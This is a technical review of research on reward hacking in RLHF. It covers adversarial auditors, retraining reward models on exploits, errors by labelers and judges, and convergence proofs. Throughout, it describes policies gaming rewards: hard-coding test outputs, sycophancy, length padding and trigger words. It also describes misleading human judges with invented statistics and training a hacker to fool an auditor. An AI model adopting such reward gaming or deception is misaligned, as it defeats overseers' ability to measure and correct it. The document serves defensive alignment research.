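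The auditor reads the reward model's internal activations, the 4,096 numbers from which the reward model computes its score. These can differ between good responses and exploits even when their scores are similar. In a test with 500 good responses and 500 exploits, all with high scores, the reward model gave the two groups average scores of 0.91 and 0.89. The auditor estimated the probability that a response was genuine, averaging 0.89 for the good responses and 0.21 for the exploits. GPT-4, which read only the text, separated the groups less well, with averages of 0.78 and 0.34.

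To learn this, the auditor needs examples of exploits, and some of the hacker's high-scoring responses may simply be good. Beigi and colleagues therefore give each one a suspicion score, (1 − C) · G, which they calculate from a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt:

- G measures the excess reward. It is the hacker's lead over the preferred response, divided by the preferred response's lead over the rejected one. If the rejected, preferred and hacker responses score 1, 2 and 4, G is 2.
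- C measures whether the hacker's response differs from the rejected one in the same way as the preferred one does. It is the cosine of the angle between the two differences in activation space, so 1 means the same direction.

When G = 2, a response with C = 0.9 has a suspicion score of only 0.2, because its high reward seems to come from the qualities that people preferred. If C is 0.1 instead, the score is 1.8. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this score can miss exploits that lie along the preferred direction, including those caused by faults in the preference data.

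The hacker's reward is r(x, y) + 0.5 · log A, minus a KL penalty, where A is the probability the auditor assigns to the response being genuine. If A is 0.05, the log term lowers the reward by about 1.5, so the hacker learns to find exploits that the auditor misses.

This game can stall if one side gets too far ahead, so Beigi and colleagues add measures to stabilize it. For the first 200 steps, the auditor updates once for every five updates of the hacker. Without this phase, the final policy cheated on 25.5% of coding tasks instead of 18.4%. After the first 200 steps, the auditor updates only when its average estimate for the hacker's recent responses is above 0.5, meaning that the hacker is fooling it. The auditor also trains on up to 1,000 stored exploits from earlier in the game. The hacker trains against a slowly changing average of past auditors, so its target doesn't change suddenly.

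In the second stage, the policy earns the gated reward

r(x, y) · A^γ, with γ = 2 or 3.

With γ = 2, a response that scores 0.9 is left with a reward of 0.73 if A is 0.9 but only about 0.04 if A is 0.2. On average, genuine responses with high scores kept about 80% of their reward, and exploits kept 5% to 7%.

Multiplication works only if the scores are positive. A response that scores −2 would get −0.08 at A = 0.2, so the auditor's penalty would raise its reward. A developer would have to rescale Bradley–Terry scores, which can be negative. The scores that Beigi and colleagues report seem to lie between 0 and 1, which avoids the problem.

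### Gating compared with retraining

Beigi and colleagues also retrained the reward model once on the hacker's responses and trained a policy against it without the auditor. This comes closest to a direct test of retraining against a defense that acts during policy training, because both use exploits from the same hacker. They measured three behaviors:

- Code gaming is passing programming tests by cheating, for instance by writing the expected outputs into the program.
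- Sycophancy is giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees.
- Length bias is writing longer responses than the task needs.

Ordinary reinforcement learning with PPO made all three worse, so a useful measure is the share of this rise that each defense removes:

(rate under PPO − rate under the defense) / (rate under PPO − rate of the starting policy).

With Llama-3.1-8B, PPO raised code gaming from 3.8% to 56.9%. Retraining lowered it to 32.3%, removing 46% of the rise, and gating lowered it to 18.4%, removing 73%. The table gives the same calculation for the other defenses and behaviors.

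| Defense | Code gaming | Sycophancy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger KL penalty | 25% | 41% | 40% |
| Adv-RM | 39% | 60% | 72% |
| Retraining on the hacker's data | 46% | 73% | 79% |
| ARA's gated reward | 73% | 93% | 92% |

The results for two other 7-billion-parameter models were similar. Across all three models, retraining removed 44% to 46% of the rise in code gaming, while gating removed 69% to 76%. For sycophancy, retraining removed 70% to 75% of the rise and gating removed 92% to 95%.

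A single round of retraining therefore helped a lot, particularly against sycophancy. But it also reduced helpfulness in the sycophancy experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, where the helpfulness score was 79.2 under PPO, 70.4 after retraining and 78.6 with gating. The retrained reward model may have learned to penalize some useful qualities along with the flattery.

### Whether exploits and defenses carry over

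Training changed behaviors that earned the hacker no reward. Training on code gaming alone raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on sycophancy alone raised its rate of code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. This supports the view that exploitation spreads from one behavior to another, and suggests that developers who repair only the first behavior they notice may miss others.

The auditor's protection also carried over from one exploit to another, but unevenly. Beigi and colleagues measured detection by the chance that the auditor rates a random genuine response above a random exploit, so guessing gives 0.5. An auditor trained on sycophancy and tested on length bias, or the reverse, scored 0.75 to 0.77. An auditor trained on code gaming and tested on either of those, or the reverse, scored only 0.55 to 0.62.

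The effect on policies followed the same pattern. By the share-of-rise measure, ARA trained on length bias removed 84% of the rise in sycophancy. ARA trained on sycophancy removed only 23% of the rise in code gaming, compared with 73% when it was trained on code gaming. A defense can cover a related exploit it wasn't trained on, but it gives much less protection if the policy shifts to a very different one.

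### Replies from supporters of retraining

Beigi and colleagues explain the advantage of gating by calling retraining a "one-time fix" that the policy can eventually get around, while the auditor keeps checking responses throughout training. But a retrained reward model also scores every response, and the auditor, like the reward model, is frozen while the policy trains. If the policy found an exploit that fooled both the reward model and the auditor, nothing in ARA would adapt.

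One argument for freezing the auditor is that it has already faced a hacker trying to evade it, so an ordinary policy should be easier to handle. Supporters of Adv-RM can make the same argument for a reward model that has survived a trained attacker. In both cases, the protection depends on how thorough the earlier search for exploits was.

The comparison was also uneven. The auditor was trained over many updates, and the hacker adapted to it each time. The reward model was retrained only once, and no attacker then searched it for new weaknesses. Bukharin and colleagues found that a second round of retraining helped, and in the relabeling experiments the gains continued for about three rounds. ARA's advantage may therefore come partly from repeated training against an adapting attacker, which more rounds of retraining could also provide.

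Beigi and colleagues measured the same three behaviors before and after retraining, so their results can't show whether the policy moved to a new exploit outside those three. The sycophancy that remained shows that the repair was incomplete.

Baldo and colleagues also tested only one round and had no dedicated attacker. Their pairs came from habits that one policy happened to develop, so the reward model may have kept weaknesses that a deliberate search would have found. Both groups compared retraining with a method of their own, so they had less reason to look for the best way to retrain.

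Of the two methods, only Dynalize keeps changing while the policy trains, so it is the better test of whether defenses need to adapt. When Baldo and colleagues added its penalties to the retrained reward model, the policy scored higher on benchmarks than with that reward model alone. A developer could therefore retrain between runs to remove known exploits and use penalties during each run for those that remain.

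## Who decides that an output is overrated

Retraining can remove only the errors that the labeler catches. If the labeler also overrates a response, it enters the training data as the preferred response in a pair or is left out. Developers can get labels from people, a stronger model, disagreement between reward models, or rules and known answers. Experiments with a gold model avoid the problem because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. The relabeling experiments by Wolf and colleagues therefore show what the loop can do with perfect labels.

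### What a wrong label does

Consider many pairs of one kind, each with an exploit and a better reference response. The labeler picks the reference in a share p of them, and nothing in the text tells the reward model which labels are wrong. If m is the reference's score minus the exploit's, the average Bradley–Terry loss is

−p · log σ(m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−m).

Its derivative with respect to m is σ(m) − p, so the loss is lowest when σ(m) = p, which gives

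m = log( p / (1 − p) ).

With 95% correct labels, the reference ends up 2.94 points above the exploit. The margin falls to 1.39 at 80% and to zero at 50%. Below 50%, the exploit scores higher, so retraining strengthens the exploit.

Random labeling errors therefore weaken a repair long before they reverse it, but a weakened repair can still fail. If something unrelated adds two points to the exploit's score, the exploit again outscores the better output when the labels are 80% accurate, but not when they are 95% accurate.

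A labeler's overall accuracy can hide a serious failure. Suppose a labeler correctly labels every example of 19 out of 20 equally common kinds of exploit, but mislabels every example of the twentieth. Its labels are 95% correct, yet retraining on them raises the score of the twentieth kind. The next search will find more of that kind, because the other 19 no longer score highly. The labeler's accuracy then falls, even though the labeler hasn't changed.

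In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reach a similar conclusion from 58 studies of verifiers, the programs and models that decide whether an answer is correct. Random errors mostly slowed a policy's learning, but wrong approvals that the policy could learn to trigger sometimes stopped progress or caused a collapse, even when they were rare at first. The verifiers in these studies rewarded the policy directly, but a retrained reward model passes its labeler's mistakes on to the policy in much the same way.

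### Disagreement between reward models

Adv-RM's label is the easiest to obtain, since it needs only a second reward model. In their simulation, Bukharin and colleagues measured the correlation between the two models' disagreement and the gold score. It was −0.05 on the starting policy's responses and −0.70 on the attacker's. Squaring these figures shows that disagreement accounts for about half of the variation in gold score among the attacker's responses and almost none among the starting policy's. The target model gave both sets similar scores, so the difference in correlation does not come from one set scoring higher.

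It is unclear which measure of disagreement they used, because the same symbol stands for both the plain spread between the scores and the weighted difference r₁ − λ · r₂. The plain spread seems more likely. The weighted difference depends mostly on the second model's score, which should track quality even on ordinary responses, so the correlation between the weighted difference and quality on those responses should be well below −0.05.

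Disagreement can therefore label the extreme responses that a trained attacker writes, but it can't replace people or a strong judge in labeling a policy's ordinary outputs. Bukharin and colleagues also conclude that subtracting disagreement from the reward during policy training, as some ensemble methods do, may mostly add noise.

Disagreement also can't reveal a bias that all the models share. Suppose two reward models each overrate confident falsehoods 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would overrate the same falsehood only 1% of the time. If they learned the bias from the same preference data, this could happen up to 10% of the time, and at 10% they would agree on every mistake. Adding a third model trained on that data would not help much.

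Panels of language models also make correlated errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges were worth only about two independent votes. By the usual formula for correlated votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), this corresponds to an average correlation ρ of about 0.44 between the judges' errors.

### A stronger model as judge

Bukharin and colleagues had two large language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's Llama 405B, judge the same kinds of attack as their human annotators did. The table gives the percentage of Adv-RM's attacks that each judge confirmed were worse than the responses they had outscored.

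| Target | Humans | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Nemotron 70B | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron 340B | 79 | 76 | 82 |

On the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron, where the exploit was gibberish inside a long text, people confirmed 83% of the attacks, while Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. Llama 405B did well on the other two targets, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain its failure here. This Nemotron model is built on a Llama model, so the judge and the target may share a weakness, though one case can't establish this.

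Each model judge saw every pair in both orders, and its verdict counted only if it chose the same response both times. Llama 405B's 24% therefore excludes both pairs where it chose the gibberish twice and pairs where its choice changed with the order, and Bukharin and colleagues do not report how the other 76% split between the two. A developer could drop the inconsistent pairs, but the accuracy of the remaining labels would depend on that split. If the judge chose the gibberish twice in 8% of pairs, 75% of the remaining labels would be correct. If it did so in 38%, only 39% would be correct, and retraining would strengthen the exploit.

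The two judges also differed on TextFooler's synonym attacks. DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 27% to 56% of them, depending on the target, while people confirmed 13% to 20% and Llama 405B confirmed 1% to 2%. So the choice of judge can change both how many exploits a developer finds and how many good responses get a bad label.

According to Gupta and Joshi, language model judges accept wrong answers more often than they reject correct ones, although some reward models do the opposite. A judge can also become less accurate as the policy improves. In one study they describe, a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. The labels in later rounds may therefore be less accurate than a test of the judge before the first round would suggest.

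Training against a better judge does not fully solve this. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies exploited judges of every size that gave verdicts without reasoning first. Policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write responses that also fooled the gold judge, the stronger model meant to measure true quality. One of these policies reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark this way.

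### Human judges

People easily recognize a repeated prompt or missing punctuation, but they have more trouble with a wrong answer that comes with a good argument. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter policies to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, or ten minutes for a program.

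After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the share that was correct barely changed. The table shows the percentage of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct.

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6 | 47.9 |

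The judges stayed careful, using the full three minutes on answers from both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the programs written after training. The trained policies supported wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations, and their wrong programs often passed the tests the judges wrote.

However, these results may not reflect ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They still accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. The original figures may therefore show how people respond to a policy that has badly exploited its reward, but they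 are weak evidence that standard training produces such a policy.

Even under that reading, the figures matter for retraining, because the loop deliberately collects exploits. They can't be used directly in the formula, since Wen and colleagues had people judge single outputs, not pairs. But if annotators preferred a convincing wrong answer to a plain correct one in 60% of pairs, the margin would be log(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, and each retraining would push the reward model to score the wrong answer higher.

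Giving labelers more time probably helps. The correct answers for the passage questions came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. A developer who adds only 1,000 pairs per round can spend longer on each one than a developer who needs a million.

Reading a model's internal activations, as ARA's auditor does, might catch errors that people miss. Wen and colleagues tried a related method on the activations for the policy's own programs. The method detected flawed code almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than guessing on their own policy. Success on planted flaws may therefore not carry over to flaws that arise unintentionally in training.

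### Known answers and rules

When a problem has a known answer, a program can label responses without judging their quality. Gupta and Joshi report that one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers to the MATH-500 problems but accepted no wrong ones. A language model judge in the same study rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

Rules are less reliable when they test only part of what matters. A program can pass every test and still be wrong. In another study, an attacker found passing but known-incorrect repairs for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark. A correct final answer can also follow from bad reasoning. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* gives the example of evaluating (x⁵ − 1)/(x − 1) at x = 1. The solver cancels x − 1 and gets the expected answer, 5. Canceling at x = 1 means dividing by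 zero, but the step would be marked correct if its label were based on the final answer.

The rules that label APRM's planted errors compare each altered step with the gold step:

1. The altered step must stay close to the original. It can't be an exact copy, and its length must be between half and twice the original's.
2. A program compares the algebra in the two steps and evaluates both at test values, where possible.
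3. Further checks look for illegal operations, theorems whose conditions don't hold, inconsistent units and misused variables.

Some of these checks detect differences from the gold step, but a difference isn't always an error. Suppose the gold step calculates the probability of an odd roll as 1/3, and the altered step correctly calculates the probability of an even roll as 2/3. The numbers differ, so the comparison could mark a valid step as wrong. The generator would then earn a reward whenever the reward model accepted that step, and the reward model would learn to reject valid work.

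Juneja and colleagues do not report how often the rules make such mistakes. There is some indirect evidence that the labels were good enough, because the trained reward model agreed better with human labels on part of the PRM800K dataset than the competing models did. That evidence is limited because Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong.

### Cases that test the definition

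An exploit is an output that scores higher than a reference response but is actually worse. Some common behaviors of trained policies are hard to label under this definition.

Suppose a reward model gives an extra point to any response that opens with "Certainly". A correct answer with that opening is as good as the same answer without it, so it is overrated but not an exploit. Labeling it worse would teach the reward model to penalize a harmless word. The useful pair to label is one in which a wrong answer with that opening outscores a correct answer without it.

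Such pairs matter because a policy can learn to produce the word instead of solving the problem. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker wrongly accepted any response containing a trigger. With a correct checker, the policy's accuracy was 85.6%. It stalled at 64.3% when the trigger was opening with "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when the trigger was the word "python".

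If every response remains correct but opens with "Certainly", no single response is worse than its reference, even if users find the policy tiresome. The fault is the repetition, which labels on pairs of responses can't capture, as with the counseling policy's "Okay".

Heavy formatting, a quirk of the over-trained policies in the Adv-RM experiments, is hard to label because its value depends on the prompt. Headings and bullet points may help someone follow a recipe but annoy someone who asked a yes-or-no question. A rule that always marks the more formatted response as worse would create a large penalty for formatting even on prompts where it helps, so the labeler has to judge each pair with its prompt.

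A good answer in an unusual style is the hardest case for labels based on disagreement. For example, a correct and clear explanation written as a dialogue might score 1.5 under the target model but −2 under a second model trained on few dialogues. With λ = 10, the weighted difference is 1.5 + 20 = 21.5, which is above the filter's cutoff of roughly 18 to 20. The answer would enter the training data as the losing response even though it is better than its reference. Repeating this over several rounds could train the reward model to penalize anything unfamiliar.

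In the simulation this mistake was rare, since nearly all the attacks had very low gold scores. Annotators did not confirm 17% and 21% of the attacks on the two Nemotron targets as worse, though these figures include pairs they considered about equal. Having people check 100 of the roughly 1,000 pairs in each round would measure the error rate to within a few percentage points.

### Which direction of error does more harm

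A labeler can rate a response too high or too low. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, compared the two errors on a task where a program can calculate the true reward exactly. Their 4-billion-parameter policies explained why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked an action. Each decision depended on ten features, such as the user's role and whether the data was private. These features have only 124,416 combinations, so a program can check them all and find which features were enough to determine a decision. An explanation earns a high true score if it cites those features and few others.

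Policies were trained for 150 steps against flawed verifiers, and their true score was measured at the end. The starting score was 0.73. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

| Verifier that supplied the reward | Average error | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Asks only whether the cited features are enough | Too high | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Asks only whether the needed features are cited | Too high | 0.69 |
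| Checks only the decision | Too high | 0.71 |
| Treats similar features as the same | Slightly too high | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | Too low | 0.82 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | Too low | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | Too low | 0.64 |
| Uses rules with one missing | Too low | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Has a language model identify the cited features | Slightly too low | 0.87 |

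The policy learned to pad its explanations when trained with the two verifiers that ignored irrelevant citations. In one run, it went from citing about five features to almost nine, and a typical padded explanation cited eight features when three mattered. The verifier that checked only the decision gave nearly every response full marks, so the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

Heavy random noise did about as much total damage as padding. The difference between the two directions appears only after accounting for how often each verifier ranked a worse explanation above a better one. Arunkumar and colleagues fitted the loss of true score, compared with exact training, as

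damage ≈ β · s · u,

where s is the share of pairs that the verifier ranked wrongly and u is the share of training steps that gave a usable signal. The coefficient β was 1.81 for verifiers that scored too high and 0.77 for those that scored too low. For the first padding run, s was 0.209 and u was 0.547, so the formula predicts a loss of 0.21. The actual loss was 0.20.

For the same amount of misranking, scoring too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as scoring too low. A second implementation gave a ratio of 3.2, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The padding verifier caused an average loss of 0.22 points in the original runs but only 0.02 to 0.10 points in the new ones, and the researchers could not explain why. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the asymmetry better than its size.

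Other evidence is mixed on whether wrong approvals or wrong rejections do more damage. Gupta and Joshi report a coding experiment with two verifiers that had the same gap between their acceptance rates for correct and incorrect programs. The policy scored 16.0 when most of the errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong approvals, compared with 20.8 without errors. But Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study of school mathematics problems that found wrong rejections more damaging.

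The asymmetry plausibly arises because a policy can produce more and more of a bad behavior that the verifier overrates, while underrating a good response reduces the reward for good work but doesn't reinforce any particular bad behavior. Arunkumar and colleagues accordingly recommend verifiers that err on the low side. In a retraining loop, a developer could apply this by leaving out pairs on which the judges disagree, so that a doubtful response does not enter the data as a winner.

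The study tested one narrow task and trained policies against the verifiers without a reward model in between, but its method of checking verifiers should still be useful for checking labelers. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues had each verifier score prepared explanations of known quality, including complete, partial and padded ones. The verifier that checked only the decision misranked 50.4% of the pairs of explanations, no better than guessing. A developer could likewise give a labeler pairs of outputs whose correct order is known, for each kind of exploit found so far. If the labeler ranks a share p of the pairs correctly for one kind of exploit, log(p/(1 − p)) estimates how large a margin retraining on its labels can produce for that kind.

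## Whether the loop converges

Even with perfect labels, retraining might never end, because a policy could keep finding new exploits or go back to old ones. Whether the loop converges depends on what the word means. It can describe three different outcomes:

- **The search fails.** An attacker or policy trains against the latest reward model and finds no exploit.
- **The two sides reach a Nash equilibrium.** Neither the attacker nor the reward model can do better by changing its behavior while the other stays the same.
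- **The reward model is correct wherever a policy can go.** No policy that training could produce would write an exploit.

If the reward model is correct on every output a policy can produce, a search for exploits must fail. But a search can also fail because it is weak, so the failure of Adv-RM's own attacker is limited evidence that the reward model is correct.

An equilibrium can leave exploits in place too. Suppose a reward model can penalize exploit A or exploit B but not both, and the policy wins a point whenever it uses the one that isn't penalized. If each side chooses at random with equal odds, they are in equilibrium because neither can gain by changing its strategy, but half of the exploits still succeed.

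### A cycle between two exploits

Suppose a policy can give an honest answer, use exploit A or use exploit B, and the original reward model scores these 1, 3 and 2. In each round, the policy learns to write whatever scores highest. If that is an exploit, a labeler marks it as worse than the honest answer, and the developers retrain the reward model from scratch. The retrained model gives an exploit a score of 0 if it is in the training data and its original score otherwise.

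| Exploits in the training data | Honest answer | A | B | The policy writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 2 | A |
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 | B |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0 | A |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | The honest answer |

Developers who train only on the latest exploit alternate between the second and third rows forever, even though only two exploits exist. Those who keep all the data reach the last row after two rounds. This is a reason to train APRM's reward model on errors from earlier generators and ARA's auditor on stored exploits.

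Real data should be less prone to cycling, because one round of new pairs usually covers more than one exploit. The possibility of a recurring cycle partly motivated the experiments in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. But when each policy started afresh, the collapse did not recur, even with a reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 pairs.

Keeping all the data is not enough if the supply of exploits is unlimited. Suppose the honest answer scores 1 and there is an endless series of worthless exploits, where exploit k scores 1 + 2/k. The first scores 3, the second 2 and the third 1.67. Each round removes the highest-scoring exploit, and the policy moves to the next. The largest error in the reward model keeps shrinking, but the policy's true quality stays at zero because some exploit always scores slightly more than the honest answer.

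A KL penalty can stop this. With a penalty weight of τ, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of an exploit against the honest answer by e^(lead/τ), where the lead is the exploit's score minus the honest answer's. If τ is 0.1 and the starting policy is at least 20 times as likely to write the honest answer as any one exploit, an exploit needs a lead of more than 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3, to become more likely than the honest answer. Only the first six exploits have a lead that large, so after six rounds no single remaining exploit can become more likely than the honest answer, though their combined probability might still exceed it.

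Retraining can also remove many exploits at once. If the reward model learns from a few examples that missing punctuation is bad, it may lower the scores of all unpunctuated responses. The number of rounds then depends on how many kinds of exploit the reward model has to learn separately.

### Counting counterexamples

Learning theory offers a way to count the rounds. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies a learner that proposes a rule to a teacher. The teacher either accepts the rule or returns a counterexample, a case the rule gets wrong. Angluin calls each proposal an equivalence query, because the learner is asking whether its rule is equivalent to the true one.

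In one of Angluin's examples, the learner must work out which of two poker hands wins. It might propose that the first hand wins if it contains two or three cards of equal value. A pair of twos against a pair of jacks is a counterexample, because the twos would win under this rule but lose in poker. An exploit is likewise a counterexample, because the reward model ranks it above a better response.

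Suppose there are N candidate reward models, exactly one of them ranks every pair correctly, and the labels contain no errors. Each exploit rules out at least the candidate it was found against. If the developers always choose a candidate consistent with every label so far, they need at most N − 1 exploits to find the correct one.

A halving strategy is much faster. For each pair, the developers use the ranking that most of the remaining candidates give. When that ranking is wrong, they discard every candidate that gave it, which removes at least half of them. They need at most log₂ N exploits. For 1,024 candidates, that is 10 exploits instead of as many as 1,023.

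A majority vote among reward models may not itself be a reward model. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with rankings. Suppose three reward models rank responses X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. A majority then ranks X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X. No set of scores can reproduce this, because X would have to score higher than itself.

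A learner that must choose one of the candidates may therefore need all N − 1 counterexamples. For example, suppose each of 1,024 candidates approves a different response and rejects all the others, and only one response is good. Every wrong candidate then makes two errors, approving a bad response and rejecting the good one. An attacker that shows the developers only wrongly approved responses eliminates one candidate at a time. If the developers instead see one of the current candidate's two errors at random, half the time it will be the good response, which reveals the correct candidate. They therefore need only about two counterexamples on average.

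This is an argument for searching for underrated good responses as well as exploits, as REFORM does. A preference pair already gives some information about good responses, because it includes a better response along with the exploit.

Braverman and colleagues prove a more general result for counterexamples that don't favor either direction of error. The process that picks a counterexample must return the same case if the proposed rule and the true rule trade places. The learner can then choose among the remaining candidates so that each counterexample has at least a 50% chance of eliminating half of them. With 1,024 candidates, it needs no more than about 20 counterexamples on average. Adv-RM's attacker looks only for overrated responses, so it doesn't meet the condition and this faster rate isn't guaranteed.

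### Where the count fails for neural networks

**The number of candidates is enormous.** A reward model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 128 billion possible settings. Many settings give the same rankings, but counting them all puts even the halving bound at 128 billion exploits. Adv-RM added about 2,000. If a few thousand pairs are enough, it is because neural networks generalize from examples, which the bound doesn't account for.

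**The candidate reward models may not include a correct one.** Suppose that answers improve up to 300 words and then get worse, but the reward model can learn only that longer is better or that shorter is better. Training on short answers makes it favor length, and the policy writes extremely long ones. Retraining on those alone makes it favor brevity, and the policy writes almost nothing. Keeping all the data doesn't help, because either rule sends the policy to an extreme.

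*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that when no available reward model matches human preferences exactly, the one that fits best depends on which responses are in the data. The paper concludes that standard RLHF may then miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

**Labels contain errors.** In the counting argument, a single wrong label can eliminate the correct candidate for good.

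The argument assumes that the learner never repeats a mistake that a label has corrected. But gradient training lowers the average loss, so a reward model can still rank some of its own training pairs wrongly.

**No search is certain to find a remaining exploit.** Angluin's teacher always returns a counterexample if there is one. Angluin also shows how to replace this teacher with random tests. After proposal number i, the learner checks

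(1/ε) · ( ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2 )

random cases and stops if the rule gets them all right. The chance of ever stopping with an error rate of ε or more is then at most δ. For an error rate of 1% and a 5% chance of being wrong, the developers would check 508 pairs for the third reward model.

But this guarantee covers only pairs like those sampled. A policy trained against the reward model may come to write mostly the kind of response that made up the remaining 1% of errors.

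### A guarantee for relabeling with a strong KL penalty

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a more encouraging result for a loop that relabels the policy's outputs. In each round, the current policy and the starting policy each write a response to the same prompt, and a labeler picks the better one. The developers refit the reward model to all labels so far, then switch to the policy that is optimal for that reward model under a KL penalty.

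The measure of success is regret, the policies' total shortfall from the best possible policy over T rounds. Wu and colleagues show that regret grows no faster than the logarithm of T. The bound on the average shortfall per round therefore falls roughly as (log T)/T, or by a factor of about 7.5 between round 1,000 and round 10,000.

Unlike Angluin's count, the proof allows for random disagreement among labelers, but it assumes that one of the available preference models exactly describes how labelers choose. If labelers consistently prefer a convincing falsehood, the loop trains the reward model to score that falsehood higher.

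No special search is necessary because of the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy's probability for any response is at most e^(1/τ) times the starting policy's. Under a strong penalty, a response that is very unlikely under the starting policy therefore stays unlikely under the optimal one. Earlier methods with similar guarantees favored uncertain responses to learn about them, but Wu and colleagues found in simulations that sampling from the current policy worked about as well.

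This supports relabeling without an attacker, but only when the penalty is strong, because the factor e^(1/τ) also multiplies the bound on regret. The factor is 2.7 when τ is 1 and about 22,000 when τ is 0.1. With rewards on the same scale and the penalty weight of 0.0001 from the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, it would be e^10,000, and the bound would be too large to be useful.

### APRM's convergence theorem

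*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the game between the generator, which plants errors, and the reward model, which is meant to catch them, has at least one Nash equilibrium. It also proves that a suitable training algorithm converges to a unique equilibrium, with the remaining distance shrinking by at least a constant factor per step in the long run.

The existence theorem is sound. Each player chooses probabilities over a finite set of actions: token sequences up to a maximum length for the generator, and "correct" or "incorrect" for the reward model. As the proof requires, the payoffs change continuously with these probabilities, and each player's payoff is concave in its own policy, meaning that it never curves upward.

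The convergence theorem depends on a longer chain of reasoning:

1. Each player's payoff includes a KL penalty and a bonus for varied behavior, which make it strongly concave in that player's own policy. This means that it curves downward by at least a fixed amount.
2. Because both payoffs are strongly concave, the game as a whole is strongly monotone. Roughly, if two training runs start from different policies, the players' updates bring the runs closer together.
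3. The players' gradients don't change too abruptly.
4. Under these conditions, optimistic gradient descent-ascent (OGDA), which uses the previous gradient to dampen oscillations, converges to the equilibrium.

The first step is correct, but the second does not hold in general. The third needs a further restriction, because the gradients of the KL and variety terms contain the logarithm of a probability and grow without bound as that probability approaches zero. The last step follows from known results if the policies' probabilities stay far enough from zero and the learning rate is small enough.

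### Testing the step from concavity to monotonicity

Strong concavity describes how a player's payoff responds to changes in that player's own strategy. Monotonicity also depends on how the players affect each other. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) notes that every monotone game is concave but that the reverse is false.

A simple class of games shows what is missing. Let x and y be the two players' policies, written as vectors, and let their payoffs be

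xᵀAy − (m/2)‖x‖² and xᵀBy − (m/2)‖y‖².

The matrices A and B describe how the policies interact, and m is the strength of the regularization, the terms that discourage extreme policies. To test monotonicity, take two pairs of policies that differ by u in the first player's policy and v in the second's. The game is strongly monotone if

m(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²) − uᵀ(A + B)v

is always at least some positive constant times ‖u‖² + ‖v‖². The product uᵀ(A + B)v can be as large as half the norm of A + B times ‖u‖² + ‖v‖², where the norm is the most that the matrix can stretch a vector. So m must be greater than half the norm of A + B.

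In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so A + B is zero and any positive m is enough. *Evolution of mixed strategies in monotone games* (2022) proves that two-player zero-sum games are monotone even without regularization. Any other game of this form needs strong enough regularization.

Suppose that x and y are single numbers, A and B both equal 1, and m is 0.5. Each player's payoff is strongly concave in its own number, and x = y = 0 is an equilibrium. But at x = y = 1, each player's gradient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so both players increase their numbers and move further from the equilibrium. The regularization of 0.5 is too weak because it is less than half the norm of A + B, which is 1.

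APRM's payoffs are not zero-sum, as adding them shows:

| Generator's step and the verdict | Generator | Reward model | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, accepted | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong, rejected | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Correct, accepted | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct, rejected | −1 | −1 | −2 |

We can see how much regularization this requires in a simplified game, where the generator makes a step wrong with probability p and the reward model accepts any step with probability q. The generator's average payoff is then pq + p − 1, and the reward model's is (1 − 2q)(2p − 1). The coefficient of pq is 1 in the generator's payoff and −4 in the reward model's. These coefficients add up to −3, so the regularization must be stronger than 1.5.

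Juneja and colleagues weight the KL and variety terms at 0.01 each. Together, these terms add a curvature of 0.02/(p(1 − p)) for the generator and 0.02/(q(1 − q)) for the reward model. When the probabilities p and q are both one half, each curvature is 0.08, about 19 times too small.

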